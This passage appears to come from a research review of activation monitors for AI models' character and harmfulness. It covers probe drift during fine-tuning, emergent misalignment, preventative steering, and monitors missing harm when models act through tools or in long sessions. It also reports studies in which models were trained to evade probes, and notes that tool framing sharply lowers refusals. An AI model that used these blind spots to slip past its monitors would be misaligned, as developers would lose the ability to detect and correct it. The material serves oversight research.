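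In a similar result, Fel and colleagues found that Mistral's harmfulness direction rotated by about 50 degrees when they used a frozen copy to score its answers, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Under attached training, the direction rotated by up to 62 degrees and the probe's performance fell much more. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old probe on labelled examples.

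Tsatsos's results are encouraging for monitors of harmful requests, but part of what survived fine-tuning may have been sensitivity to alarming words. In another test set, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. The probes detect a property of the user's prompt, which fine-tuning does not change, whereas a probe for the model's own character has to track something that fine-tuning may change.

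Other kinds of adaptation can degrade an old probe's performance much more. *Prompt tuning* and *prefix tuning* leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that the model processes along with the input. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on activations from the original prompt had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after these methods had adapted it. F1 combines how many of the labels a probe finds with how many of its findings are right. Padding the prompt to the same length had a similar effect, so at least some of the loss may come from the longer input rather than from what the vectors learned.

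Probes can also stop working quickly while a model is still training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the change. Full recovery also required stretching or mixing 16 to 64 dimensions, so correcting for a single angle could not have repaired these probes. The paper recommends making probe recalibration part of any procedure for monitoring a model during training.

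## What a persona monitor can miss

A persona monitor, which reads a model's character or traits from its activations, can miss harmful behaviour because its direction never covered the relevant trait, because fine-tuning or an unusual context has changed how the model encodes the trait, or because the rest of the network now responds differently to a signal that the monitor still reads correctly. A developer with labelled examples could tell these failures apart:

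| Failure | Original monitor | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trait never covered | Fails on the original model too | Another direction detects the trait |
| Encoding changed | Worked before, fails now | A refitted probe succeeds |
| Use changed | Still works | The model behaves differently at the same reading |

### Traits outside the monitored direction

Lu and colleagues tested how well the Assistant Axis predicts harm. They told a model to play each of 275 roles and asked it each of ten unrelated questions in every role, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. They measured the projection of each first answer on the axis, then continued every exchange with each of 440 harmful questions. Less assistant-like first answers tended to precede more harmful second answers, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52. A straight-line prediction from the first projection would therefore explain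 about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

Harmful answers were very rare when the first projection was at the assistant end. A low projection was harder to interpret because it shows that the model has left its default character but doesn't identify the new one. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Suppose the assistant is at (6, 0), the angel at (2, 3) and the demon at (2, −3), and the axis runs along the first coordinate. Both roles have a projection of 2, so a monitor needs the second coordinate to tell them apart.

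A model can also behave badly while its reading is normal. In the conversation where Qwen played an information broker, a series of requests for explanations brought the uncapped model's projection back into the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in only half of the runs.

The projection depends heavily on what the user has just said. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's projection from the text of the latest user message alone. Technical and practical questions kept the projection high, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice lowered it. A monitor with a fixed threshold might therefore flag harmless fiction and miss a harmful request phrased as a practical question.

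Lu and colleagues doubt that one direction captures the whole assistant character. They call the assumption of linearity "likely flawed", suspect that their roles leave out some dimensions of character, and think the weights may encode some aspects that never appear explicitly in the activations. Failing to find a direction for a trait also isn't evidence that the trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not extract one trait's direction from a model, but the researchers recovered it from a related fine-tuned version.

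### Persona vectors during fine-tuning

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which give each trait its own direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes each vector as the difference between the model's average activations on answers that show a trait, such as "evil", and on answers that show its opposite.

Chen and colleagues used these vectors to track how fine-tuning changes a model's character. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then expressed the trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to find suspicious datasets before training. A strong correlation makes a vector useful for comparing fine-tuned models, but a developer can't infer from it how often an alarm would be wrong.

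Nghiem, Ho and colleagues measured those error rates in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that results from narrow training. For example, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

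Their monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along directions computed in the original model. They trained a regression on some datasets to predict the rate of misalignment from this movement, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets.

| What the monitor read | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
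|---|---|---|
| One "evil" persona vector, linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven unrelated concepts, random forest | 36.9% | not compared here |

The seven traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. The unrelated concepts included humour and formality. The single persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints, but it flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Adding directions did not help when a linear regression combined them, and this method missed more dangerous checkpoints than the persona vector did. The improvement came from using a random forest to combine the relevant directions. A random forest is a nonlinear method that can respond to the pattern across them.

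The pattern matters because distance along the main direction of change does not alone determine how a model behaves. Two Llama checkpoints had moved about equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless training can also move a model a long way. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either safe or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports, the safe training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still classified most checkpoints correctly, missing 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagging 0.9% of the safe ones.

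These results depend on calibration. The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the same monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, so its scores kept most of the information and the misses came from the old threshold. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it with data from that model. It then missed 16.4%.

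Refitting did not solve the problem for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because the monitor measures movement from the starting model and has little to detect if the harmful change came earlier. Even under favourable conditions, the monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later.

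### Preventative steering

Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. In preventative steering, a developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the residual stream during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, training no longer pushes the weights to produce it.

Suppose a model's projection on the "evil" vector is 0, and the training data would be easiest to fit if it were 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection reaches 2. If the developer instead adds 2 by steering during training, the weights don't need to change in this respect, and the projection returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to contribute 4 to reach the same total, and the projection rises to 4 when the steering stops.

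Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, saw a change in this direction when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the persona being only one part of how the model learns openly harmful data. The arithmetic above gives a simpler explanation, provided the steering stopped when training ended.

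Preventative steering puts less pressure on a model to re-encode a trait than ablation does, because it supplies the information instead of removing it. But a low reading on the same vector afterwards is weak evidence of success, because the method discourages change along that vector. The model could have learned a related trait that the vector doesn't cover. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the original work did not check whether the method affects refusals of harmful requests.

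### How narrow training changes persona representations

A monitor built before fine-tuning can work afterwards only if its directions still represent roughly the same traits. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still steered the finished chat model. The directions therefore kept their effect on behaviour through much more training than a typical fine-tune involves, but a direction that steers well may not detect a trait well.

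Emergent misalignment involves more than one character trait. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and assistant identity became weaker. The Assistant Axis might detect the loss of assistant identity, but a monitor for a single trait such as sycophancy could miss most of the change.

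Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the shift in activations is enough to cause harmful behaviour. They ran Qwen3.5-27B and a version fine-tuned on insecure code on the same coding requests, and averaged the difference between their activations. When they added this difference to the original model's activations, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks. They computed the difference only from the request tokens, so the relevant change was present before either model had written any code. Because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, the result mainly shows weaker refusal rather than unprompted misconduct.

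A developer can't compute this difference until the fine-tuned model exists. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a vector computed beforehand would work instead. They used Chen and colleagues' method to compute a misalignment vector in the original Qwen2.5-32B chat model. Adding it to that model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%. But ablating it in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, which was 27.3% with the ablation and about 21% without. Ablating a direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own misaligned answers reduced the rate to about 10%.

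The original vector therefore captured one way to make the model misbehave, but apparently not the main way this fine-tuning did so. The experiment tested how the vector affects behaviour, so it does not show that a monitor reading the vector would have missed the change.

Directions from different kinds of harmful training also differed. Drake and Eberstadt computed four directions, one each for insecure code, bad medical advice, bad financial advice and bad sports advice. After they adjusted for directions along which activations vary widely in general, the cosines between the four ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from separate training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs cannot explain most of the difference. A monitor fitted to one kind of harmful training could therefore be poor at detecting another.

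*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found much more in common between domains. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The four directions that captured most of this difference in one domain had an average overlap of 0.513 with those from other domains, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.00078.

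The two results may not conflict. Nadaf measured what prompts do to a model before harmful fine-tuning, whereas Drake and Eberstadt compared the answers of models after it. The adjustment also makes a large difference, lowering the cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Harmful fine-tuning plausibly uses some shared persona directions along with others specific to the training data.

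The choice of text can even change the sign of a monitor's result. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter chat model on insecure code with LoRA and measured how its activations moved along the misaligned direction. The activations moved towards misalignment on the answers used to compute that direction, but slightly away from it on 200 ordinary answers from the original model. A monitor that checked only the sign on the ordinary answers would have been wrong, since some of these fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time. A comparison with a matched harmless fine-tune would still have given the right result, because models trained on secure code moved further away.

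Fine-tuning can also weaken the distinctions between characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave three versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 prompts, each telling the model to play a different character. One was the original, another had learned insecure code, and the third had learned secure code. They summarised how many directions carried the variation between characters with the participation ratio,

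PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions of variation. Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 16/4 = 4. Variances of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total but give 16/7, or about 2.3.

At the final layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the two was only about half a percentage point. A monitor at a middle layer could therefore detect little of this change, and one that tracks an average projection could miss it at any layer. If two characters' projections move from 1 and 9 to 4 and 6, the average stays at 5 even though the model distinguishes them less.

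The researchers ran each kind of training only once on this model, but they saw related changes in behaviour in three other models. One of them, GPT-4o, answered a moral questionnaire in character and chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

### Whether training can hide persona information

None of these studies shows that training can make a monitor miss persona information that the model still uses. That risk is inferred from work on other concepts, mainly from Fel and colleagues, who trained models to evade probes for harmfulness and file-peeking. Drake and Eberstadt's failed ablation comes closest, but they did not check whether the original vector could still detect the trait, and their fine-tuning did not push the model to evade a monitor.

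Nadaf's experiments, by contrast, suggest that the model did not re-encode the persona along other directions. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Re-encoding should have brought some misalignment back. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning too broadly to test for re-encoding.

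Nadaf also tried to remove the persona by editing the weights of misaligned models. The misalignment survived, and about 97% of the activation pattern that carried it re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. A monitor reading that subspace would still have had a signal to detect. This evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model.

A direct test would repeat the attached-gradient training of Fel and colleagues with a persona monitor, on a task that rewards the unwanted trait. Suppose the original monitor then missed the trait but a refitted one detected it, and removing what the refitted monitor detected changed the model's behaviour. This would show that training had moved information that the model still used.

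### Correct readings with different consequences

A monitor can read a signal correctly and still mislead us about what the model will do. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found an example in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating computer administration, were malicious. A small group of attention heads in layer 12 carried much of the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used a similar mechanism, so security training had mostly adapted an existing one.

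Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, for example by replacing a command's full name with a standard alias. Foundation-Sec classified all the original scripts correctly but missed 19 of the 153 rewritten ones, while Llama missed none. In the failures that Fetterman examined most closely, the attention heads still produced a signal that the script was malicious, but feed-forward layers added a competing signal that shifted the classification towards harmless.

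A monitor that read only those heads' output would have been right about the script, but it would have missed the reversal and so been wrong about the model's answer. The reversal happened before layer 13, so a monitor reading the whole residual stream at that point might have detected it.

Fetterman also found a warning sign that did not require rewritten scripts. Removing one command's name from ordinary malicious scripts lowered Llama's confidence score for their being malicious by 1.60 on average, but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. That command was also the one whose alias fooled Foundation-Sec in all four tests. Comparing how two models respond to the same input change can therefore reveal a difference in use that a probe alone would miss, although four tests are too few to estimate how reliable the method is.

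A persona monitor would fail in the corresponding way if it gave a normal assistant-like reading when the model's later layers no longer connected that character with refusing harmful requests. Fetterman's result makes this plausible, but it concerns a classifier for scripts and does not show that the same thing happens to a model's character.

### Monitors fitted in one context and used in another

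The same weights can also use a signal differently in different settings. Many models now act through tools, writing structured commands that search a database or edit a file. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests, presented as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. All eight refused less often with tools. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma 4 12B's fell from 93.5% to 78.0%.

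Showing the models the tools reduced refusals by 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points, even when the instructions were to reply in conversation. Telling the models they were agents, without showing them any tools, had little consistent effect.

The models still represented harmfulness. Probes could read it from the residual stream, and the signal transferred between conversation and tool use. But a model needed a much higher harmfulness reading to refuse with tools than in conversation. Suppose refusal requires a reading of 3 in conversation and 5 with tools. At a reading of 4, the model would refuse the request in conversation but execute it with tools. A developer who calibrated the monitor on conversations would expect a refusal in both settings.

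In the seven models that pass every token through all their feed-forward neurons, Rodríguez and colleagues also found neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. Ablating one setting's neurons weakened the harm signal in that setting more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. The harm directions transferred well, but a refusal direction fitted on conversations may not predict or control refusals when the model uses tools. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test persona directions, which could transfer better or worse.

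Long sessions create a similar problem. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of real coding sessions at several points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would say it has no preferences in a new conversation might choose Python after a long session. In tests on one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style than they did after filler text of the same length. The change often appeared by the first point tested and did not keep growing.

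Lu and colleagues found that models stayed within the assistant's range on the axis in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. Ding and colleagues' results could differ because their sessions were longer, because their models used tools, or because they scored written answers and did not examine activations. Stating a preference is also not harmful in itself. But a developer who calibrates a persona monitor on short chats has little evidence about how it will perform after hours of tool use.

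People can also construct inputs to mislead activation monitors, so a monitor's accuracy on ordinary prompts may overstate its reliability against an attacker.
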